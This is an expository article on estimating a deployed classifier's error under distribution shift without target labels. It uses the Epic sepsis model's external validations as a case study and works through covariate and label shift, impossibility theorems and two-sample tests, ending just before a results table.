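# Estimating a model's performance on a new domain, and how the answer depends on model complexity

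## The problem: a model trained in one place and used in another

Estimating performance under distribution shift means judging how often a predictive model will be wrong on data that differ from its training and test data. The problem arises whenever a model is used in another hospital, another country or a later year. The developers can measure accuracy on the original data because they know the correct answers. In the new setting, the inputs are available immediately, but the correct answers come late, cost money to obtain or never come. The question is how much anyone can infer about the model's accuracy there from old data with answers and new data without them.

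### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and treatment works best when staff catch it early. Epic Systems, a leading US vendor of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that computes a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100 from a patient's record every few minutes. Epic built the first version on data from three health care organizations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

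Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis prediction model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of the data used to develop the model. Its AUROC was 0.63. With alerts set to fire at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations.

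Nobody saw this beforehand, partly because Epic had published little about the model's performance. Karandeep Singh, the study's corresponding author, pointed out in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) that the developer alone decides what to test and what to report in a confidential information sheet. The software also gave no warning, because it produces a score for every patient whether or not the score is meaningful. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes this as a general trait of machine-learning systems, which "tend to fail silently". A hospital that wanted to check the scores would have had to wait, because clinicians can often tell only afterwards whether a patient had sepsis.

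Anyone estimating the model's performance at Michigan would also have had to decide what counts as sepsis, and part of the gap comes from differences in that definition. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, as Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team used clinical criteria. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but did not call its analysis wrong. Epic replied that the Michigan definition was too broad.

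A later study at the same medical center shows how much such choices affect measured performance. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model on 77,582 hospitalizations in three ways. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. The likely reason is that the model uses clinicians' orders, such as antibiotics, as inputs, so a high score partly reflects a clinician's existing suspicion of sepsis.

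The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for those nine hospitals, and a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across all outside validations of the model.

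The same review also covers another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. Epic's own figures for it pool to 0.80, and outside validations pool to 0.79. Epic's headline figures for the two products were about equally good, so a buyer comparing them could not have known that the Deterioration Index would keep its performance on average while the other product lost much of its own.

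Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past records. The AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures or better, so a change of setting does not always worsen performance. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another. They advise hospitals to validate locally, which requires collecting labels. Many hospitals do validate their models. In a 2024 survey analyzed by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 71% of the hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models. The methods in this field estimate performance when those labels are not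 yet available or never will be.

### The task, and four kinds of answer

The distribution that supplied the training and test data is the *source domain*, P. The distribution the model meets in use is the *target domain*, Q. The *deployed model*, f, is a fixed classifier that assigns each input x a label, here 0 or 1. A risk score turns into a classifier once somebody picks an alert threshold. In the set-up that Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use, the person judging f has n labelled examples from P and m unlabelled inputs from Q. The *source error* and *target error* are

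err(f; P) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P,

err(f; Q) = the same probability when (x, y) comes from Q.

Labelled source data give a direct estimate of the first. The task is to state something justified about the second.

Error in this sense counts a missed case and a false alert equally, so it is a cruder measure than a hospital would choose. The 2021 Michigan counts imply about 6,100 false alerts on top of the 1,709 missed cases, which makes an error of roughly 20%. A model that never raised an alert would have had an error of 7% but been useless. Most of the theory still uses this measure because it makes the mathematics simpler.

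The most informative answer is a single number, such as an estimate that f will be wrong on 12% of target inputs. The estimate can be too high or too low, and without labels nobody will notice. An upper bound is less informative, since it only guarantees that the target error does not exceed some value, but it is the natural choice when someone must decide whether the worst case is tolerable. A bound that is true but too large to be informative, such as "at most 100%", is called *vacuous*, and many published bounds are vacuous on real models.

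Sometimes it is enough to know whether a model does worse on the new domain, without estimating its error there. Nguyen and colleagues call a model deteriorated when err(f; Q) > err(f; P), and a change of distribution that causes this is a *harmful shift*. The *false alarm rate* of a test for harm is how often it flags a harmless shift, and its *detection rate* is how often it flags a harmful one. A test that flags every shift has a perfect detection rate but is useless, because it also flags every harmless shift.

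The remaining option is to decline to answer because the available data do not support any statement about f on Q. The hospital should then collect labels or leave the model switched off. Declining is legitimate, and sometimes the only justified option, because no method can produce a number, a bound or a verdict without some assumption that ties Q to P.

### A one-dimensional example

For example, suppose each input is a single number x, uniform on [0, 1] in the source and on [0.5, 1.5] in the target. On the source, the correct label is 1 if x is at least 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The deployed model has learned a cut-off of 0.42 instead. It errs only on inputs between 0.4 and 0.42, so its source error is 0.02.

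Researchers sort shifts by what stays the same. Starting from this source, three other targets show the kinds apart.

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change in distribution while the correct label for each input stays the same. In symbols, Q(x, y) = Q(x)P(y | x). If the inputs crowd into [0.3, 0.5], f is wrong on a tenth of them and its error rises from 0.02 to 0.10. If they crowd into [0.5, 1] instead, its error falls to zero.
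- *Label shift*: the class frequencies change while the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so Q(x, y) = Q(y)P(x | y). On the source, 60% of inputs have label 1. If that share rises to 90%, f's error becomes 0.03, because all its mistakes fall in that class.
- *Concept shift*: the correct label for the same input changes. If the true cut-off moves to 0.6 and the inputs stay as they were, f's error jumps to 0.18.

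The last case is the worst for anyone without labels, because the unlabelled data look exactly as they did on the source, and examining them cannot show that the error has grown ninefold.

The sepsis model probably encountered all three kinds of shift at once. Hospitals differed in their mix of patients, and the share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 4% to 12% across the nine hospitals in the multi-hospital study. Replacing billing codes with clinical criteria is a concept shift, because the same patient record can get a different correct label.

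Two quantities measure distance, one between distributions and one between classifiers. The *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

In the example, the event "x is below 0.5" has probability 0.5 on the source and 0 on the target. No other event's probability differs more between the two, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

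*Disagreement* is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different labels. A classifier with its cut-off at 0.45 disagrees with f on 3% of source inputs and on no target inputs, since the target starts at 0.5. Disagreement can be computed without labelled data, which is why many methods build on it. If the second classifier gives the true label for every input, its disagreement with f equals f's error.

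### How rich a set of possible truths

The true labelling rule is unknown, so a method needs a set of candidate classifiers, called the *model class*, H. In the example, H could be the class of all thresholds, "1 if x is at least t", or the larger class of all intervals, "1 if x lies between a and b".

The usual measure of a class's richness is its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold labels the left one 1 and the right one 0. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because they can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points, no interval can include the outer two and leave out the middle one.

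VC dimension ignores where the data actually fall. *Rademacher complexity* takes that into account by asking how well a class can fit pure noise on a sample from a given distribution. Draw n inputs, give each a random label σ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the member of H that matches these labels best. With the outputs of h also written as +1 and −1, the complexity is the average best fit:

R(H) = E[ the maximum over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

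On two inputs from the uniform source, thresholds match three of the four possible coin-toss patterns perfectly and score 0 on the fourth, for an average of 0.75. Intervals match all four and average 1. If the distribution instead puts every input at the same point, thresholds average only 0.5 because they can fit less noise on these data, even though their VC dimension is still 1.

Nguyen and colleagues use source labels to narrow H to the models whose source error is at most a small chosen amount. This subset is the *source-consistent set*. If H is the class of all thresholds and the chosen amount is 0.02, the set contains the cut-offs from 0.38 to 0.42. Any model in the set other than f is a *rival model*. It fits the source about as well as f does but may differ from f on the target.

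The answer now depends heavily on the choice of H. Nguyen and colleagues observe that with a simple class, such as linear models, labels from one region of the input space can determine the predictions in another. With a very complex class, some rival will disagree with f almost anywhere the source data are sparse, so most shifts look harmful. If the class is too limited to contain the true function, a harmful shift can look harmless, because the members of the class may all agree on the target and all be wrong.

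In the example, half of the target inputs fall between 0.5 and 1, where source labels exist. If the correct labels there have not changed, f makes no mistakes on that half. The other half lies above 1, and f labels all of those inputs 1. No source input fell there, so we cannot measure f's error above 1 from the source data.

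## Choosing the assumption that links source to target

In the one-dimensional example, half of the target inputs lie above 1, beyond every source input, and the data are consistent with two cases. If the correct label above 1 is always 1, the deployed model f makes no mistakes on the target. If the correct label drops back to 0 above 1, f is wrong on half of the target. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in both cases, so any method returns the same estimate in both and is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, so ruling one out requires an assumption.

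Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this. Someone who knows the full source distribution, labels included, and the distribution of target inputs, Q(x), can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions leave a single possible Q(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. If only one Q(y | x) is possible, it and Q(x) together determine every classifier's error. If two candidates remain, consider a classifier that, wherever they differ, outputs a label that the first candidate makes less likely than the second does. Its error is higher under the first candidate, and the data fit both. A particular classifier f may happen to have the same error under both candidates, but this isn't guaranteed.

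Therefore, no estimator works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues accept that this includes their own, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence scores. Their example has a source whose inputs form two bell curves, one per class, and a target with the same two curves in different proportions. Label shift and covariate shift each explain this target perfectly, but they generally imply different errors for f. The paper claims that the errors differ for every f, but they are equal when the source classes are balanced and f's decision boundary is midway between the curves.

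Suppose the only input is a yes-or-no blood test, and f predicts illness whenever the test is positive. The test is positive for 20% of source patients and 40% of target patients. The table shows 1,000 patients in each case, which makes the gap easy to see.

| | Source | Target, if covariate shift | Target, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, ill | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Positive test, healthy | 80 | 160 | 40 |
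| Negative test, ill | 80 | 60 | 240 |
| Negative test, healthy | 720 | 540 | 360 |
| Error of f | 16% | 22% | 28% |

Under covariate shift, a positive test still means a 60% chance of illness and a negative test a 10% chance. Under label shift, 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones still test positive, but far more patients are ill. Both target columns contain 400 positive tests, and that count is all we can learn from the unlabelled data. The choice of assumption matters more than the error rates suggest, because f misses 60 ill patients under covariate shift and 240 under label shift.

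### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Covariate shift identifies the target error as long as the source covers every region where the target has inputs. Since the chance that f is wrong on a given x is the same in both domains, the target error is

err(f; Q) = Σ Q(x) · P(f(x) ≠ y | x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x) / P(x)] · P(f(x) ≠ y | x).

The last expression is an average over the source, with each input weighted by w(x) = Q(x) / P(x). *Importance weighting* estimates it from n labelled source examples by adding up the weights of the examples that f gets wrong and dividing by n. In the blood-test example, positive tests get a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and negative tests a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The model is wrong on 80 source patients with positive tests and 80 with negative tests, so the estimate is (80 × 2 + 80 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 22%, as in the table.

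A cruder calculation needs only the largest weight. If no input is more than k times as likely on the target as on the source, the target error is at most k times the source error, as Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. For the blood test, the bound is 32%. The bound is useful when the source error is close to zero, but it soon becomes vacuous if the labels are so noisy that even the best classifier errs often.

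Uneven weights cost precision. A weighted average of n examples is roughly as precise as a plain average of

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

examples, a number known as the *effective sample size*. The blood-test weights reduce 1,000 patients to an effective 800. When the inputs of the one-dimensional example crowd into [0.3, 0.5], a fifth of the source examples get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0, so 1,000 examples are worth 200.

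The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. Suppose the source inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the target is the same curve moved s units to the right. The effective sample size is then about n · exp(−s²). With 10,000 source examples, a shift of one unit leaves the equivalent of about 3,700, two units leave 183, and three leave roughly one. The reductions multiply across independent inputs, so a shift of half a unit in each of 20 inputs leaves 67. The effective sample size computed from an actual sample can be higher than this formula gives, because the inputs that would carry the largest weights are so rare on the source that the sample contains none of them.

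The weights are usually unknown, and estimating them is hard with many inputs. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating the full ratio for tabular data. It sorts each feature, and f's output, into ten bins, then looks for the most even weights that give the source the same share of data in each bin as the target. Its estimates of target error were 30–70% better than the strongest competing methods' estimates.

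How much has to match between source and target depends on the model class H. Amoukou and colleagues prove that matching a set of averages is enough when those averages can express every pattern of disagreement between two members of H, provided some member also does well on both domains. A richer class has more such patterns, so more has to match. Even for thresholds, matching the mean alone is not enough. If half the source is at −1 and half at 1, while half the target is at −2 and half at 2, the means agree, but a cut-off at 1.5 divides the target in half while all of the source falls below it.

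### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Label shift suits cases where the label causes the inputs, as when an outbreak makes more people ill without changing what the illness looks like. The model's error rate within each class then stays the same, and only the target's class frequencies are unknown. An evaluator can recover them from f's *confusion matrix*, the table of how often f gives each label to members of each class.

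On the source, f flags 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If a share π of target patients is ill, f should flag 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) of them. It actually flags 40%, so

0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.4, which gives π = 0.6.

The target error is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 for missed patients plus 0.1 × 0.4 for false alerts, or 28%. Weighting ill source patients by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and healthy ones by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 gives the same result. Garg and colleagues list this approach as BBSE, along with an alternative, MLLS, which chooses the class weights that make the target inputs most likely.

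Label shift requires one weight per class, so it needs far less data than covariate shift, which requires one per input. The calculation depends on how well f separates the classes. Solving for π means dividing by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which doubles any error in the measured share of flagged patients. If f flagged 15% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.05, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move π by 20 percentage points. If f flagged both groups equally often, the equation could not determine π.

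### Where the source has no data

Importance weighting fails where the source has no inputs, because the denominator of w(x) is zero there. This is the *support problem*, where the support of a distribution is the region its inputs come from. In the one-dimensional example, source inputs between 0.5 and 1 get a weight of 1, and those below 0.5 get 0. The weighted estimate of f's error is zero, but it leaves out the half of the target above 1. The covariate shift assumption does not help there, because it only requires labels to match on inputs that the source and target share, and they share none above 1.

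Only a restriction on the labelling function can fill the gap, and how much it tells us about the target error depends on how rich the model class H is. If H contains only thresholds, every threshold that fits the source data assigns the label 1 to all inputs above 1. This agrees with f, so f's target error is 0. If H contains intervals, the upper end of the interval can lie anywhere from 1 upwards, so f's target error can be anything from 0 to 50%. Raising the VC dimension from 1 to 2 has replaced an exact answer with a range that gives almost no information. But the exact answer depends on the threshold assumption. If the correct labels drop back to 0 above 1, anyone who assumed thresholds will report a target error of 0 when it is actually 50%.

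Dong, Liu and Mao, in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace a fixed class of labelling functions with degrees of belief in each candidate function, given the source and target samples. They measure how uncertain the target labels remain under these beliefs and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error.

Another possible restriction is smoothness. Ben-David describes a Lipschitz condition, under which inputs with different labels must be at least a fixed distance apart, and calls it unrealistically optimistic for natural tasks. A milder version requires only that the boundaries between classes pass through regions with few inputs. If that version holds, along with covariate shift and enough overlap between source and target, there is an upper bound on the error from giving each target input the label of its nearest source example. But part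 of the bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source examples and d the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving that part takes 2,048 times as many examples.

Some methods try to avoid the support problem by training a model on internal features that look alike in both domains. The theory behind them does not require common support. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which such a method reaches the best possible value of its objective while the target error is arbitrarily bad.

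### The impossibility theorems

Most of the formal limits concern *domain adaptation*, in which a learner uses source labels and target inputs to produce a new classifier for the target. The constructions used to prove these limits also rule out estimating the error of a fixed f, even though that seems easier.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions: covariate shift, a small *discrepancy* between the domains, and the existence of a member of the class H with low error on both domains. The discrepancy is small when no two members of H disagree much more often on one domain than on the other. They proved that covariate shift combined with either of the other assumptions does not guarantee low error on the target. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling function gives the learned classifier an error of at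 least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

An example shows why small discrepancy fails. Suppose [0, 1] is divided into tiny steps, with all source inputs on the odd steps, labeled 0, and all target inputs on the even steps. A threshold classifier can barely separate the two domains, because any interval holds nearly the same share of each. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and both possibilities satisfy covariate shift because no input occurs in both domains. Any classifier's target error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A fixed f that labels everything 0 is either always right on the target or always wrong. Requiring the domains to share their support changes little, since the source could give the even steps so small a probability that a sample would almost never include them.

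The other combination, covariate shift plus a classifier that is good on both domains, fails when the target inputs occupy a small part of the source's range. Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which importance weighting can make the classifier worse. With the labels swapped to suit the thresholds used here, the source is uniform on [0, 1], with label 1 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 0 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold on the source is 0.7. If the target labels are 0, that threshold is always wrong on the target, and training on the weighted source data replaces it with one that is always right. If the target labels are 1, the 0.7 threshold is always right, and weighting replaces it with one that is always wrong. An importance-weighted estimate of the 0.7 threshold's error would be 100% in both cases. The second case looks like a violation of covariate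 shift, but source and target inputs can be placed on alternate steps above 0.9 so that no input has two labels.

No clinician would expect labels that flip between neighbouring steps, but the theorems show that covariate shift alone does not exclude them. Excluding them requires some limit on how complicated the labelling function can be. Small discrepancy together with a classifier that is good on both domains is enough for learning, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

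Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, granted much more. In the version that *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states in full, covariate shift holds, no input is more than twice as likely on the target as on the source, and the discrepancy is zero. The class H has just two members, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect on the target. A single labelled target example would show which. Without one, the source and target samples together must number at least

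√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure.

Suppose half of all possible inputs have label 1, scattered without any pattern, and the target contains either only those inputs or only the others. Finding out which requires a target input that also appears in the labelled source sample. For ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, this takes at least 23,000 examples with 30 yes-or-no features and about 8 × 10¹⁴ with 100. An accurate estimate of the target error of a model that always predicts 1 would also reveal which inputs the target contains, so estimation needs just as many examples. Importance weighting does not avoid the problem, because learning the weights from samples is limited by the same shortage of repeated inputs.

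A low VC dimension for the target task therefore does not guarantee that a modest sample will be enough. Knowing a simple class that contains a perfect classifier for the source is more helpful. Ben-David notes that ordinary training on source data then also succeeds on the target, given covariate shift and a limit on the weights. Smoothness lowers the sample size that the 2012 theorem requires, but that size still grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings most of the large sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect, while the size of the labelled part depends only on the VC dimension.

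Some models return a set of plausible labels instead of one. A hospital might require that, for every diagnosis, the set includes the correct answer for at least 90% of the patients who have it. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, ask whether source labels and unlimited target inputs can certify this when the shift is unrestricted. Returning every label always meets the requirement but is uninformative. Smaller sets are harder to certify because two possible target domains can produce the same data even though a diagnosis occurs in some region of the inputs in one and is absent from that region in the other. A rule that meets the requirement in both has to include the diagnosis throughout much of the region, which makes its sets needlessly large in the domain where it is absent. The result concerns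 the size of prediction sets, not the error of a fixed classifier, but needlessly large sets resemble a vacuous error bound in that they are valid but not useful. Han and colleagues stress that the result does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or any other assumption that ties the target to the source.

### What a practitioner can check

Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that a subject expert could judge for a concrete task. They thought very few of the assumptions in use met this and their other requirements. Data can still expose some bad assumptions.

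Overlap is the easiest assumption to examine. True importance weights average 1 over the source when the source covers the whole target. In the one-dimensional example they average only 0.5, because the source misses half of the target. A small effective sample size is another warning sign. The method of Amoukou and colleagues provides a further check, because it has no exact solution when no weighting of the source can match the target's averages. The procedure then uses the nearest averages it can reach and still returns a number, so the user has to look for this problem. Matching the averages does not prove overlap, because the target may lie in a gap in the middle of the source.

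Unlabelled data can contradict label shift. In the blood-test example, label shift requires the share of positive tests to lie between 10% and 60%, whatever the share of ill patients. A second test allows a stricter check. Suppose it is positive for 50% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones on the source. If 60% of target patients are ill, it should be positive for 38% of all target patients, and a measured 25% would refute label shift. A match would be weaker evidence, since covariate shift can produce the same inputs.

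No such predictions follow from covariate shift, because it is compatible with any distribution of inputs. Evidence for or against it has to come from knowledge of how the labels arise. Anyone who knew that Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently could have rejected the assumption without seeing any patient records.

One partial test of a restriction on the labelling function is to hide a region of the source, fit the function class to the rest and check whether the fitted function predicts the hidden labels. Success shows that the class extrapolates within the source, but it may still fail outside the source.

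Checks made without target labels cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a random fraction of the labels changes, yet all importance weights equal 1, the effective sample size equals the full sample size, and the estimated target error equals the source error.

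## Testing whether the inputs have changed

Unlabelled data can at least show whether the inputs have changed. The standard tool is a *two-sample test*, which checks whether a sample of source inputs and a sample of target inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The test uses a statistic that grows as the samples differ more, such as the gap between their means. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the two distributions are identical. If the p-value falls below a *significance level* fixed in advance, usually 5%, the test flags a change. The test's *power* is the probability that it flags a change when one has occurred.

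The significance level limits how often the test raises a flag when nothing has changed. It doesn't limit the overall false alarm rate, because a powerful test will also flag shifts that are real but harmless. Repeating the test adds more false alarms, about 18 a year for a daily test at the 5% level on inputs that never change.

### Testing for any difference at all

Suppose a hospital records 50 yes-or-no features for each patient, and all 2⁵⁰ combinations (about 10¹⁵) are equally likely on the source. On the target, only a random half of the combinations occur. This is a large shift, with a total variation distance of 0.5, but each target patient individually looks like an ordinary source patient. The only sign of the change is that two target patients share the same combination twice as often as two source patients do, and repeats are rare until the sample reaches about √(2⁵⁰) = 2²⁵,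 or 34 million patients. The same arithmetic explains why a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

In general, testing whether a distribution on n binary features is uniform takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, as Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) recall in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. With 100 features, that is about 10¹⁵ patients. Detecting a smaller shift takes more samples. The number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the total variation distance that the test must detect, according to *Uniformity Testing over Hypergrids with Subcube Conditioning* (2023). For 50 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

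These figures assume that the tester knows the source distribution exactly. Usually both distributions are known only through samples. With N possible inputs, the test then needs at least N^(2/3) samples instead of about N^(1/2), a result cited in *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004). For 50 binary features, N^(2/3) is about 10 billion. If the inputs are real numbers, no finite sample is enough.

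Kifer and colleagues' second objection to total variation is that it counts differences that don't matter in practice. For example, if two distributions of real numbers are alike except that one never produces a number whose ninth decimal digit is 5, their total variation distance is about 0.1.

### A limited class of distinguishers

As a remedy, Kifer and colleagues proposed comparing probabilities only on a chosen family of sets. Someone monitoring pollution across a region, for example, might use only rectangles or circles on the map. The distance between two distributions is the largest change in probability of any set in the family. If the inputs are single numbers and the family contains every set of the form "below t", this distance is the statistic of the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (KS test), apart from a factor of 2 in their definition.

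Bun and colleagues developed the idea into a general theory. A *distinguisher* is a rule g that answers 1 or 0 for each input, and G is the class of distinguishers that the tester considers. The *fooling distance* between P and Q is

dist_G(P, Q) = the maximum over g in G of |P(g(x) = 1) − Q(g(x) = 1)|.

When G contains every possible rule, the fooling distance is the total variation distance. With a smaller class, it can be zero for two different distributions, which means that no rule in G distinguishes them.

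In the original one-dimensional example, the threshold at 0.5 gives a fooling distance equal to the total variation distance, so a richer class would not increase the fooling distance. In the impossibility example, where source and target inputs lie on alternate tiny steps, the total variation distance is 1, but the fooling distance for thresholds is close to zero.

A tester for G must accept when the distributions are identical and raise a flag when their fooling distance exceeds ε. In between, either answer is allowed. If G has VC dimension d, a sample of order d/ε² is enough. For each g, the tester compares its frequency in the target sample with its probability on the source, and it raises a flag if any gap exceeds ε/2. The proof uses *uniform convergence*, the theorem that a sample of this size estimates the probabilities of all members of G at once to within ε/2. If the distributions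 are identical, then no gap exceeds ε/2. If some distinguisher's probability has changed by more than ε, its measured gap still exceeds ε/2, because the estimate is off by at most ε/2.

The number of features no longer appears in the bound, except through d. With ε = 0.1 and constants left out, the bound gives

- 100 examples for thresholds on a single risk score (d = 1),
- 5,100 for linear rules on 50 features (d = 51),
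- 100 million for a class with d = 1,000,000.

This bound can be very loose for a particular source. Bun and colleagues tighten it using Rademacher complexity. If the Rademacher complexity of G on m source inputs is at most ε/16, then about m samples plus a term of order 1/ε², which also depends on the tolerated chance of failure, are enough. The tester first assigns random labels to the target sample and measures how well G can fit them. If the fit is much better than it would be on source data, the distribution must have changed. Otherwise, the low complexity guarantees that every distinguisher's frequency in the sample is close to its true probability, so comparing frequencies works as before.

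For example, suppose 45 of the hospital's 50 features are always 0 on the source. Source patients then have at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations of features, and even the class of all rules can fit little noise on a large sample. For ε = 0.1, the number of patients needed falls from billions to on the order of 32/ε² = 3,200.

The sample size also has a lower bound. If the Rademacher complexity on m source inputs exceeds 4ε, and m is not too small, every tester needs a sample of at least order √m. To prove this, Bun and colleagues draw m source inputs and split them by coin toss into two piles of nearly equal size. High complexity means that some distinguisher fits the coin tosses well, so it answers 1 noticeably more often on one pile than on the other. At least one pile must then be more than ε away from the source. But someone who draws far fewer than √m inputs from that pile will almost never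 draw the same one twice, and without repeats, the draws look exactly like fresh source data. A tester with so small a sample therefore can't reject the pile without also rejecting source data, which it must accept.

The upper bound is m and the lower bound is √m, which leaves a quadratic gap. Some classes need about m samples and others only about √m, so neither bound is simply loose. Unions of k intervals have a VC dimension of 2k but need only about √k samples. The class of all rules on 50 binary features has a VC dimension of 2⁵⁰, whose square root is the 34 million from the uniformity example.

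### Tests in use

These are bounds on the number of samples, not on computing time, and checking every member of a large class one by one is impractical. Training a classifier is a way to search for the best distinguisher. Mix source and target inputs in equal parts, label each by its domain, and train a *domain classifier* to tell them apart. Bun and colleagues prove that the lowest error any member of G can reach on this task is

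½ × (1 − dist_G(P, Q)).

If the best rule in G is wrong 45% of the time, for example, the fooling distance is 0.1.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turned this into a test by training the domain classifier on one part of the mixed data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. If the domains do not differ, the accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 held-out examples, so a test at the 5% level flags any accuracy above 52.6%. By their power formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test has a 94% chance of detecting a difference with 1,000 held-out examples, but only a 41% chance with 200.

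Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a more flexible classifier can pick up subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for measuring accuracy. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists the need to split the data as a reason not to use classifier-based tests on small samples.

A simpler option is to run a KS test on each feature separately. Running more tests makes a small p-value more likely by chance, so the usual *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of features. With 50 features, a 5% level becomes 0.1% for each test. Separate tests cannot detect a change in how features relate to each other. For example, two symptoms might each affect half of all patients in both domains, but occur independently in the source and always together in the target. Neither symptom's frequency changes, so the tests would miss the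 difference.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all features at once. It uses a similarity score, or *kernel*, such as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is the average similarity between pairs of source inputs, plus the average between pairs of target inputs, minus twice the average between a source and a target input. It is near zero when the distributions match. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the domain labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups give a statistic as large as the real one. The scale σ matters because a kernel that is too broad blurs fine differences. Computing time grows with the square of the sample size.

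The last approach tests the outputs of the deployed model f instead of its inputs. In the blood-test example, f flags 20% of source patients and 40% of target patients. If samples of 100 patients from each domain show these shares, a *chi-squared test*, which compares counts in categories, gives a p-value of 0.002. When f also reports a probability for each class, a KS test on each probability uses more information than the flags alone.

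Testing outputs reduces any number of features to a few numbers, but it misses every change that leaves the distribution of outputs the same. In the one-dimensional example, f gives label 1 to the 58% of source inputs that are at least 0.42. If all of those inputs moved up by 1, f would still give label 1 to 58% of inputs. The test would detect no change, even though most target inputs would lie where there are no source labels.

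### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered the test images in ten ways, including added noise, rotation and zoom, removal of images from one class, and *adversarial* changes (tiny alterations designed to make a classifier err). Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They ran the tests at the 5% significance level on samples of 10 to 10,000 target images. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected.

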